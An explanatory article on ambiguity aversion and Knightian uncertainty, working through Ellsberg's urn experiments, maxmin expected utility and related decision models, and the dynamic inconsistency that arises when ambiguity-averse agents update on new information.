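# Ambiguity aversion and Knightian uncertainty, from economics to infra-Bayesian agent theory

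## What is Knightian uncertainty, and what did Ellsberg's urn show?

Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, is uncertainty for which an agent has no single justified probability. A fair coin toss involves none, because the chance of heads is one half. Whether an untested technology will succeed is ambiguous, because nobody has a long run of similar cases from which to estimate a probability. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over otherwise similar bets with unknown odds.

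Ambiguity aversion and Knightian uncertainty come from economics, where they challenge the standard view that a rational agent always acts on definite probabilities. Since the 1980s, economists have built models in which a belief is a set of probability distributions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, later used the same tools to describe agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the world. Their most developed theory is infra-Bayesianism, the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel.

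### Risk, uncertainty and Savage's theorem

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that numerical probabilities can represent and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave the subject its modern form. In it, Ellsberg lists the situations in which Knight thought probabilities did not apply. The decision-maker may not know the relevant frequencies, may be unable to calculate the odds beforehand, or may face a unique event or an important decision that comes only once.

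An obvious reply is that people who cannot state a probability still have to act, and their actions may reveal one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure a belief by the bets its holder would accept. If someone would rather stake a prize on England batting first than on Australia doing so, that person considers England more likely to bat first, whatever statistics are available. If all of a person's bets fit together in the right way, an observer can work out the person's probabilities from them, so no uncertainty is left unmeasurable.

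The statistician Leonard Savage turned this reply into a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The theorem builds on expected utility, the rule of scoring each outcome by how good it is, weighting that score by the outcome's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown which consistency conditions make a person choose this way when the odds are given. Savage did not assume any odds. His theory starts with states, which are the possible ways the uncertainty could turn out, and acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. Its only other input is the agent's preferences among acts.

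As Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, present the result, preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates guarantee a probability distribution μ over states and a utility function *u* over outcomes. For finitely many states *s*, the agent then likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* exactly when

Σ μ(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ μ(*s*) *u*(*g*(*s*)).

The distribution μ is unique, and *u* is unique except for its zero point and unit. Savage interpreted μ as the agent's subjective probability. The theorem guarantees only that the agent's beliefs have the form of a probability, so they can still be strange.

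Savage's theory relies heavily on a postulate called the sure-thing principle, which holds that a preference between two acts should depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Suppose two bets pay the same if it rains, and you would rather have the first if it stays dry. Then you should prefer the first bet before you know the weather, however much both pay in the rain. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

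Savage offered the postulates mainly as rules that people would want to follow on reflection, and only secondarily as a description of how people choose. A careless choice that violates a postulate is therefore no objection. Ellsberg looked for a more serious challenge, a case in which thoughtful people see that they are violating a postulate and still want to.

### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's best-known case uses an urn with balls of three colours. The original urn held 90 balls, but Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use 120. In their version, 40 balls are black and the other 80 are red or yellow, and the chooser knows nothing about how those 80 are divided. One ball will be drawn at random. The chooser first picks between a bet on black and a bet on red, and then,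 separately, between a bet on black or yellow and a bet on red or yellow.

| Bet | Black drawn | Red drawn | Yellow drawn | Number of winning balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $10 | $0 | $0 | 40 |
| Red | $0 | $10 | $0 | 0 to 80 |
| Black or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 | 40 to 120 |
| Red or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 | 80 |

The typical answer is black over red, and red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow. Suppose that definite probabilities lay behind these two choices. Set the utility of $10 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, so that the expected utility of a bet is simply the chance of winning it. Then:

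1. Preferring black to red requires P(black) > P(red).
2. Preferring red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow).
3. Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of line 2 leaves P(red) > P(black), which contradicts line 1.

The contradiction is easier to see by counting balls. The chooser knows that P(black) is one third, so line 1 implies that the expected number of red balls is below 40, and line 2 implies the same for yellow. But the urn holds 80 red and yellow balls in total. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the choices, because every bet pays either $10 or nothing, and the contradiction holds for any utilities that rank $10 above nothing.

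The same two choices directly violate the sure-thing principle. Bets on black and red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Changing only that shared payoff to $10 turns them into bets on black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow. Under the principle, anyone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, but the typical chooser prefers red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second.

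The last column of the table suggests why. Each time, people take the bet whose number of winning balls they know. Adding a prize on yellow should not affect the choice, but it turns the red bet from one with an unknown number of winning balls into one with exactly 80. Etner and colleagues describe red and yellow in such an urn as complements because the chooser knows how many balls there are of the two colours together, but not how many of each.

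Ellsberg called this problem with the chooser's information ambiguity. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on how far the evidence agrees. Pessimism about payoffs alone cannot explain the pattern, because all four bets have the same best and worst outcomes, and a person who looked only at those would be indifferent among the bets. The chooser must be cautious about the range of possible probabilities, as in the maxmin rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

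Ellsberg's other problem, which many experiments copy, uses two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour and the other an unknown mixture. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the known urn whichever colour wins. No probabilities fit this either, because red and black in the unknown urn would both need probabilities below one half, and the two must sum to one. Knight had imagined nearly the same comparison forty years earlier, but he thought a man who did not know the proportions would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

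### How common the pattern is

In the 1961 paper, Ellsberg relied on answers from people he had questioned, many of them leading economists and statisticians, rather than on a controlled experiment. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", while Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. When Ellsberg last asked, Savage also chose against the sure-thing principle and stood by his choice. Many respondents still preferred the known urn when its mixture was a slightly unfavourable 49 to 51, so they were not just breaking a tie.

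Machina and Siniscalchi, in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), call the phenomenon ubiquitous in the real world, but the experimental evidence is less consistent. In *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a major review of the experiments, Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed results on what strengthens or weakens these attitudes, the psychology behind them, and how they relate to behaviour outside the laboratory.

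The prevailing finding is that people tend to avoid ambiguity when they have a moderate chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and tend to seek it when they have a small chance of a gain or a moderate chance of a loss. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested all four cases with a single design. Each of the 501 participants faced one of seven treatments, four covering these cases and three mixing gains with losses. Participants first picked a personal colour, so that the experimenters could not rig the unknown bag, and later chose between a bag of chips with known proportions and one with unknown proportions. A second task measured the known chance that each participant considered as good as the unknown bag, so that the experimenters could set aside people whose answers were consistent with indifference to ambiguity.

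| Stake | Chose the unknown bag, all participants | Chose it, near-neutral participants left out |
|---|---|---|
| Win €20, even chance | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| Win €20, one chance in ten | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, even chance | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| Lose €20, one chance in ten | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The top row is Ellsberg's own case, and it shows mild ambiguity aversion. The median participant considered the unknown bag as good as a known 48% chance, whereas some earlier studies had put the figure near 30%. In that treatment 62.9% of participants counted as near neutral, and the share was higher in the other three. The right-hand column shows the fourfold pattern clearly, but with only 17 to 26 people per row. For unlikely losses the two columns point in opposite directions, so the evidence on losses depends a good deal on how one treats near-neutral participants. The version published in 2018 has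 a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*.

Other experiments disagree about how common ambiguity aversion is. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let subjects choose which events to bet on. A large majority were neutral, many others were incoherent, and few were consistently averse or consistently seeking. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, which varied both the events and the prizes, found that aversion prevails but that ambiguity seeking is also systematic. Attitudes were closer to neutral for natural events than for Ellsberg's artificial urns, so urn results may not apply directly to markets or medicine.

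One of the most discussed explanations of ambiguity aversion, from Halevy's *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007), involves compound lotteries, in which one random draw decides the odds of the next. Each subject bet on a colour in four urns of ten balls. The first urn held five red and five black balls, and the second held an unknown mix. For the third, a randomly drawn ticket numbered 0 to 10 would set the number of red balls. The fourth had an even chance of being all red or all black. Multiplying the probabilities through gives a one-in-two chance of winning for the first, third and fourth urns. Halevy then asked subjects for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. With a prize of $20 Canadian, the average prices were $8.37 for the first urn, $6.66 for the second, $7.25 for the third and $7.74 for the fourth.

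The individual answers matter more than the averages. Across two rounds with 142 subjects, 23 priced the three equivalent urns equally, and 22 of those gave the unknown urn the same price. Of the other 119, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the known one. On this evidence, people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones nearly always fail to reduce compound lotteries to simple ones. Some of this association may come from a habit of naming round numbers, since 17 subjects priced every urn at half the prize, but it remained when Halevy removed them. Only one of the 142 subjects fitted the standard maxmin model, which assumes that people handle known odds correctly.

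Later work found a weaker link between ambiguity attitudes and the failure to reduce compound risks. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risks. Almost a quarter of all subjects who did reduce them still cared about ambiguity, and these all came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the subject pool. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found that most people reduce objective compound lotteries if the numbers are simple enough. The link between reduction and ambiguity attitudes was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was a matter of judgement than when its odds were stated. Bad arithmetic may explain some ambiguity aversion but is unlikely to explain all of it.

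### Whether a rational agent may choose this way

Some people choose as Ellsberg described, in some conditions. This descriptive finding does not settle the normative question of whether a rational agent may choose that way, because a common choice can still be an error. Designers of artificial agents mostly need an answer to the normative question, since they want to know what a well-made agent should do.

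Raiffa argued against the Ellsberg choices in the same 1961 journal issue. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet you hold on the 120-ball urn. Under plan A, heads gives you black and tails gives you red-or-yellow. Under plan B, heads gives you red and tails gives you black-or-yellow. The typical chooser prefers plan A's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so, it seems, should prefer plan A. But whichever colour is drawn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an unambiguous one-in-two chance of winning. Ellsberg replied that the coin either changes the problem or fails to make Raiffa's preferred pattern compelling.

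Ellsberg argued that a person who wants protection in case a best guess turns out to be badly wrong is not erratic, does not have circular preferences, and has no obvious reason to expect worse results in the long run. He declined to say whether such people are foolish, and admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised doubts about their rationale.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a test of rationality from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, two founders of the modern ambiguity models. By this test, a choice is rational for a person who does not regret it after hearing it analysed, with no new facts added. Many reasoning errors fail the test because people are embarrassed when someone points them out. Ellsberg's respondents who stood by their choices pass it, at least for a single draw from an urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who regard those choices as a misapplied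 habit, think a single draw makes the test too easy. They would also show the person what the same preferences imply when information arrives in stages and the person has further decisions to make along the way.

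## How does maxmin expected utility choose with a set of probabilities?

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, built the standard model of an agent who makes Ellsberg's choices on purpose. They published it in a journal in 1989. Their agent has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, so it considers a set of them and judges each bet by whichever distribution is worst for that bet. Write EU(*f*, *P*) for the expected utility of act *f* under distribution *P*. The value of the act is then

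V(*f*) = min over *P* ∈ *C* of EU(*f*, *P*),

where *C* is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that *C* also contains every weighted average of its members. The agent picks the act with the highest V, hence the name maxmin expected utility.

An older rule, which Etner and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks acts only by their worst possible outcome. A person following it would be equally willing to bet on black with an urn of 99 black balls and one white or an urn of one black ball and 99 white. Under the more flexible 1989 model, the agent maximises expected utility as Savage described if *C* holds a single distribution, and follows the older rule if *C* holds every possible distribution.

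### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler use a setting from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann in which the outcome of an act may itself be a lottery with known odds, so the agent can mix acts. On the 120-ball urn, a half-and-half mixture of the red and yellow bets pays nothing if the ball is black and gives an even chance of $10 if it is red or yellow. Two thirds of the balls are red or yellow, so the chance of winning is one third, however those 80 balls are split between the two colors.

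Most of the axioms are standard. The agent can rank any two acts, its rankings are transitive and continuous, and it is not indifferent among all acts. If *f*'s outcome is at least as good as *g*'s in every state, the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*.

The standard theory adds an independence axiom, which is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle in this setting. An agent that prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third act *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. Suppose an ambiguity-averse agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on yellow, since it knows equally little about both. If each bet is mixed, half and half, with the yellow bet, the red bet becomes a mixture with a known one-in-three chance of winning, while the yellow bet stays the same. The agent now prefers the mixture because its odds are known, but independence requires it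 to stay indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the axiom ignores hedging, the use of one uncertain act to offset another.

They replace it with certainty independence, which imposes the same condition only when *h* is constant, meaning that it gives the same outcome or lottery in every state. A constant act cannot hedge another act because its payoff is no higher in the states where the other act does badly. Mixing it in rescales all of the other act's payoffs by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount.

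The other distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture may hedge against uncertainty. This is an odd assumption to make an axiom, and Etner and colleagues compare it to writing risk aversion into the foundations of expected utility theory.

### What the theorem proves

By the representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent chooses as if it had a utility function *u* and a credal set *C* and maximised V. *u* is unique except for its zero point and unit, and *C* is unique.

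The proof also explains where the minimum comes from:

1. Among constant acts, certainty independence is just the ordinary independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies *u*.
2. Every other act gets the utility of the constant act that the agent considers equally good.
3. By certainty independence, scaling an act's utilities or adding a constant to them changes its value in the same way. By uncertainty aversion, the value of a mixture is never below the average of the values of its parts.
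4. A function with these properties is concave, and its graph is the lower boundary of a family of flat planes. Each plane corresponds to taking an expectation under one probability distribution. The set *C* collects those distributions, and the lower boundary is the minimum.

### The urn worked through

For the 120-ball urn, Hanany and Klibanoff use the credal set

*C* = {(1/3, *a*, 2/3 − *a*) : 1/4 ≤ *a* ≤ 5/12},

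where the three numbers are the probabilities of black, red and yellow. In balls, the agent is sure of the 40 black ones and allows for anything from 30 to 50 red ones. Again let $10 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0.

| Bet | Expected utility | Worst *a* in *C* | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Red | *a* | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Black or yellow | 1 − *a* | 5/12 | 7/12 |
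| Red or yellow | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |

The bet on black has a worst-case expected utility of 1/3, against 1/4 for red, and red-or-yellow has 2/3, against 7/12 for black-or-yellow, so the agent makes both Ellsberg choices. It evaluates the red bet as if the urn held 30 red balls and the black-or-yellow bet as if it held 50 red balls. Either choice alone is consistent with ordinary expected utility, as Etner and colleagues point out, but the two together are not.

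We can answer Raiffa's coin argument with the same numbers. The two halves of plan B, the red bet and the black-or-yellow bet, have maxmin values that average 5/12, but the whole plan is worth 1/2, the same as plan A. An agent that evaluates whole plans therefore agrees with Raiffa that the two are equally good. It prefers plan A's bet on each side of the coin but does not conclude that plan A is better, because the coin turns plan B into a hedge.

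### What the credal set means

The set *C* can be smaller than the set of distributions that the evidence leaves open. The description of the urn permits 0 to 80 red balls, but *C* covers only 30 to 50. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) stress in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that the 1989 theorem derives *C* from preferences, and that *C* need not match any set of probabilities given to the agent from outside.

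An observer can learn little about *C* from Ellsberg's two choices, because they follow from any interval for *a* that has 1/3 strictly inside it. To find the interval's lower end, the observer would have to ask the agent which known chance of $10 is as good as the red bet. Here the agent would answer one in four.

Even a full set of answers is consistent with different accounts of how the agent reasons. One way to build a credal set, which economists call ε-contamination, is to give weight 1 − ε to a best-guess distribution and weight ε to "anything could happen". If the best guess is an even split of red and yellow, "anything" covers every division of the 80 balls, and ε is 1/4, the result is exactly the *C* above. On this account, the agent fairly trusts its best guess and fears the worst about the remaining quarter.

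A different story starts from the economist Leonid Hurwicz's idea of weighing the best case as well as the worst. Applied to a set of distributions, it gives

V(*f*) = α min EU(*f*, *P*) + (1 − α) max EU(*f*, *P*),

with the minimum and maximum both taken over the set and α as the weight on the worst case. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci arrived at a rule of this kind in 2004 by dropping uncertainty aversion from the 1989 axioms and adding further assumptions. Suppose that an agent treats every division of the 80 balls as possible, so that *a* runs from 0 to 2/3, and sets α at 5/8. The red bet is then worth 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4, and black-or-yellow is worth 5/8 × 1/3 + 3/8 = 7/12. These are the maxmin values from the table, and the match holds for every other bet on the urn's colours too. Complete ignorance with moderate pessimism produces the same behaviour as a narrow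 range with total pessimism.

So *C* can reflect both what the agent knows and how cautious it is, and choices alone may not separate the two. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that a representation theorem is a compact redescription of a class of behaviour, and that no formal argument can derive the psychology behind behaviour from the behaviour itself. Infra-Bayesian theory avoids part of this problem by starting with the sets as hypotheses and then applying the worst-case rule to them.

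### Other rules for the same urn

Schmeidler had already published a different way to relax independence, in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). The model, Choquet expected utility, replaces the probability distribution with a capacity ν. This is a function that gives each event a weight from 0 to 1, and never gives an event less than one of its parts, but need not add up as probabilities do. Order the outcomes of an act from worst, *x*₁, to best, *x*ₙ. Then

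V(*f*) = *u*(*x*₁) + Σ [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)] ν(the outcome is at least as good as *x*ᵢ), summing from *i* = 2 to *n*.

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility, weighted by the capacity of the event that utility reaches at least the higher level. For the urn, let ν give each event its lowest probability in *C*. Red and yellow then get 1/4 each, although red-or-yellow gets 2/3. A bet with utility 0 on black, 1 on yellow and 2 on red is worth 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12, the same as under the maxmin rule.

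Choquet and maxmin values always agree when the capacity is convex and *C* is the set of all distributions that give every event at least its capacity. A capacity is convex if ν(*A*) + ν(*B*) never exceeds ν(*A* or *B*) + ν(*A* and *B*). Outside this case, each model covers preferences that the other does not. A capacity that is not convex can describe someone who likes ambiguity, which the maxmin model excludes. A credal set can record that one state is at least twice as likely as another, which a capacity cannot fully express because it stores only one number per event.

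Under the maxmin rule, doubling all the utilities in a bet doubles its value, so caution does not grow with the stakes. It can grow with variational preferences, a model by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini:

V(*f*) = min over all *P* of [EU(*f*, *P*) + *c*(*P*)].

The function *c* assigns a penalty to each distribution, and the agent worries less about distributions with a high penalty. Maxmin is the special case in which *c* is zero inside *C* and infinite outside it. If instead black stays at 1/3, *a* ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the penalty is 3(*a* − 1/3)², the red bet is still worth 1/4 and black-or-yellow is still worth 7/12. If the prize on red then rises from utility 1 to utility 2, the maxmin value rises to 1/2, but the variational value rises only to 1/3, because the agent takes less plausible distributions seriously when more is at stake.

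Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's robust control model, which they apply to macroeconomics, also belongs to this family. Its penalty for a distribution *P* is θ times the relative entropy of *P* from a reference model, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A larger θ means more trust in the reference model. If the penalty is applied directly to the urn, with a reference probability of one third for each colour, it treats all three colours alike, so the agent is indifferent between black and red. To reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, the penalty must depend on the fact that the number of black balls is known.

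Etner and colleagues credit much of the popularity of the smooth model to a technical advantage: it avoids the kinks that a minimum creates and that make calculus awkward. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give the agent a probability μ over the distributions themselves. For finitely many distributions the rule is

V(*f*) = Σ μ(*P*) φ(EU(*f*, *P*)).

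If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility under an averaged distribution. If φ is concave, an act loses value when its expected utility varies from one distribution to another. Suppose the agent considers 30 and 50 red balls equally likely and φ is the square root. Converted back to the utility scale, red is worth about 0.328 and black about 0.333, while black-or-yellow is worth about 0.664 and red-or-yellow about 0.667. The agent still makes both Ellsberg choices, but by much smaller margins than under maxmin.

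The smooth model's main attraction for theorists is that it represents the agent's beliefs (μ) separately from its attitude to ambiguity (φ). But the agent needs a probability for each possible composition of the urn, and someone who has no justified probability for red may well have none for "30 red balls" either. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived the smooth rule from axioms on preferences and studied the case in which the agent believes that data could identify the true distribution. Repeated draws from an urn, with each ball put back, would do that, but a one-off event would not.

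Savage's 1954 book contained yet another cautious rule, minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish from their own. It compares an act with the best act available under the same distribution. With a credal set and a menu *M* of available acts, the agent minimises

R(*f*) = max over *P* ∈ *C* of [max over *g* ∈ *M* of EU(*g*, *P*) − EU(*f*, *P*)].

This rule does not produce Ellsberg's choices on the urn. The greatest regret from betting on black is 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12, when red has probability 5/12, and the greatest regret from betting on red is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, when red has probability 1/4, so the bets tie. The second pair ties as well. Worse, the ranking of two acts can depend on whether a third is available. If a bet on yellow is added to the first menu, the greatest regret from red rises to 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6, while that from black stays at 1/12. The agent now strictly prefers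 black to red, although the rule ranks the new bet no higher than red.

### From unanimity to the worst case

All these rules tell the agent what to do with any pair of acts. Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, from 1986, does not. Under it, *f* is at least as good as *g* exactly when

EU(*f*, *P*) ≥ EU(*g*, *P*) for every *P* ∈ *C*.

If the distributions disagree, the agent has no preference either way, which is not the same as indifference. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019), which extends the combined model below to updating, explains that Bewley keeps independence and drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler keep that assumption and weaken independence.

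The unanimity rule ranks neither of Ellsberg's pairs. The red bet's expected utility ranges from 1/4 to 5/12, which includes black's 1/3, and black-or-yellow's ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, which includes red-or-yellow's 2/3. Etner and colleagues give an insurance example with the same structure. A person with wealth 1.5, whose utility equals their wealth, may lose 0.5 with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. Full insurance is unanimously better if it costs less than 1/6 and unanimously worse if it costs more than 1/4. In between, the rule doesn't rank the two options, but the person still has to choose. A maxmin agent buys at any price below 1/4.

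Gilboa and colleagues join the two models by giving the agent two preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective relation satisfies independence but may leave acts unranked, so it takes Bewley's form. The subjective relation has to rank everything, because the agent eventually has to choose. Two axioms connect them:

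- **Consistency:** if *f* is objectively at least as good as *g*, it is subjectively at least as good too.
- **Default to certainty:** if an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as a constant one, the agent subjectively prefers the constant one.

The red bet shows how these axioms produce a minimum. Compare it with a lottery that has a known chance *x* of paying $10. For any *x* up to 1/4, red is at least as good as the lottery under every distribution in *C*, so by consistency the agent weakly prefers red. Once *x* exceeds 1/4, the lottery is better under at least one distribution, so by default to certainty the agent takes the lottery. The agent therefore switches at exactly 1/4, which is the maxmin value of red. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given these axioms, the subjective relation need only be complete, transitive and continuous to follow the maxmin rule with the same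 *C* and *u* as the objective relation. They do not have to assume uncertainty aversion or certainty independence.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, read each distribution in *C* as the opinion of an expert. In their example, climate scientists agree that low climate sensitivity has probability 1/3, but their probabilities for medium sensitivity range from 1/6 to 1/2. One policy pays off if sensitivity is low or high, and the other pays off if it is medium or high. The experts' probabilities of success for the first policy therefore range from 1/2 to 5/6, while all of them give the second policy 2/3. Because they disagree about which policy is more likely to pay off, the government judges each policy by the lowest probability any expert gives it and picks the second.

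The weak point is default to certainty. Consistency is hard to reject, but it is compatible with much less caution. With consistency alone, a maxmin agent could use a smaller set inside the objective one, and an agent whose subjective preferences also satisfied independence would pick a single distribution from the objective set and maximise expected utility. Default to certainty makes the agent reject an uncertain act in favour of a certain outcome if even one distribution gives the act a lower expected utility, however many others give it a higher one. Gilboa and colleagues concede that this is extreme if *C* stands for hard evidence. They add that what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, like a statistician's choice of significance level.

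## Why do ambiguity-averse plans change when information arrives?

The maxmin rule ranks bets that an agent makes once, before it learns anything. But many decisions come in stages, and an agent can plan for them by deciding in advance what to do after each piece of information it might receive. An ambiguity-averse agent may make such a plan, receive information it planned for, and then prefer a different action.

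### Two properties of expected utility

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its original best plan after it receives information the plan allowed for. In Hanany and Klibanoff's formal definition, if the agent picks act *g* from a menu and then learns that an event *E* has happened, it must like *g* at least as much as any act on the menu that has the same outcomes as *g* outside *E*. The comparison is limited to these acts because someone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events will later wish that all the money had gone on the event that happened, and that wish is not inconsistent.

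In dynamic choice, consequentialism means that a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on past choices or on outcomes now ruled out. It is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, define it to mean that an agent who has learned *E* is indifferent between any two acts with the same outcomes inside *E*. Both properties are useful in practice because, as Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad*, they are the basis of backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the start.

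Expected utility with Bayes' rule has both properties, because the value of an act splits into two parts:

EU(*f*) = P(*E*) EU(*f* | *E*) + P(not *E*) EU(*f* | not *E*).

If *f* and *g* have the same outcomes outside *E*, their second parts are equal, so whichever act was better beforehand is still better once the agent learns *E*. This gives dynamic consistency. EU(*f* | *E*) depends only on outcomes inside *E*, which gives consequentialism.

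Conversely, Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a dynamically consistent expected utility maximiser must update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) similarly shows that an agent who receives signals is dynamically consistent exactly when it applies Bayes' rule to some opinion of its own about how the signals arise, which may be wrong.

### The urn with an announcement

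Hanany and Klibanoff turn the 120-ball urn into a two-stage decision. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is not, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays $10. In one version a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays $10. In the agent's credal set, as before, black has probability 1/3, red has a probability *a* between 1/4 and 5/12, and yellow has the rest.

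Before the announcement, the agent's plans are the original Ellsberg bets, because the choice of colour affects the payoff only if the ball is not yellow. The agent therefore plans to bet on black when yellow pays nothing and on red when yellow pays $10.

Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. The most common way to revise a credal set is full Bayesian updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set. For each *a*,

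P(black | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + *a*).

The probability of black is 4/7 when *a* is 1/4 and 4/9 when *a* is 5/12, so the probability of red runs from 3/7 to 5/9. The worst-case probability is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so the agent bets on black. That was its plan if yellow would have paid nothing. If yellow would have paid $10, the agent had planned to bet on red and has changed its mind.

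The plan to bet on red looked good because the prize on yellow made up for any shortage of red balls. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, that prize can no longer do so. The agent now compares 40 black balls with somewhere between 30 and 50 red ones, and it prefers black because it knows the number of black balls.

An agent that does not foresee this change can lose money for certain. Suppose utility is proportional to money and the agent starts with a ticket that pays $10 on black or yellow. Before the announcement, it will pay 10 cents to swap this for a ticket on red or yellow, because the swap raises its maxmin value by about 83 cents. If the announcement is that the ball is not yellow, the agent will pay another 10 cents to move its bet from red to black, which now looks about 16 cents better. It then has the same bet it started with and is 20 cents poorer. If the ball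 is yellow, the agent is 10 cents poorer, because its first ticket would have won anyway.

Siniscalchi agrees that agents who can end up with dominated results like this are irrational, but doesn't think every agent whose preferences change is irrational, because one that foresees the second swap can refuse the first. Siniscalchi also accepts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's regret test, but denies that everyone who passes it must be dynamically consistent, because someone might carefully examine preferences that change in this way and decide to keep them.

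### Learning from what was likely

Full Bayesian updating never discards a distribution, however badly it predicted the news. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) gives the example of Kate, who is saving for retirement and consults three experts. They give probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 that the economy will not grow. If Kate uses full Bayesian updating, she takes the first expert as seriously as the third even after learning that the economy isn't growing.

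The main alternative, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. Kate would listen only to the third expert, even though the second gave the event almost as high a probability.

In the urn example, "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + *a*, which is highest when *a* is 5/12. The agent keeps only that distribution. Once yellow is ruled out, it gives black probability 4/9 and red 5/9, so the agent bets on red. The agent therefore follows the plan it abandoned under full Bayesian updating, but now abandons the other plan.

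| Payoff if the ball is yellow | Plan before the announcement | Choice after "not yellow", full Bayesian | Choice after "not yellow", maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Black | Black | Red (reversal) |
| $10 | Red | Black (reversal) | Red |

Kovach proposes an intermediate rule, which keeps every distribution that gives the event at least a fraction ρ of the highest probability any distribution gives it. The rule is full Bayesian updating when ρ is 0 and maximum likelihood updating when ρ is 1. The agent still doesn't keep both plans for the urn, because it bets on black in both versions when ρ is below 0.8 and on red in both when ρ is above 0.8.

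Discarding distributions can also make an agent's final beliefs depend on the order in which it learns the same facts, because it may have discarded distributions that later evidence would have supported. Kovach calls this a primacy effect. Of the rules in this family, only full Bayesian updating is sure to avoid it.

Researchers do not all agree that "not yellow" should count as evidence about the urn. Dominiak and colleagues cite Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's argument that maximum likelihood suits cases in which the agent learns about the urn's composition, and full Bayesian updating suits cases in which it learns only about the ball. They place this announcement in the second group. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, points out that the announcement may suggest that the urn has fewer yellow balls than red ones. On this view, even a person who was initially indifferent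 between black and red, and so not averse to ambiguity, could reasonably prefer red afterwards.

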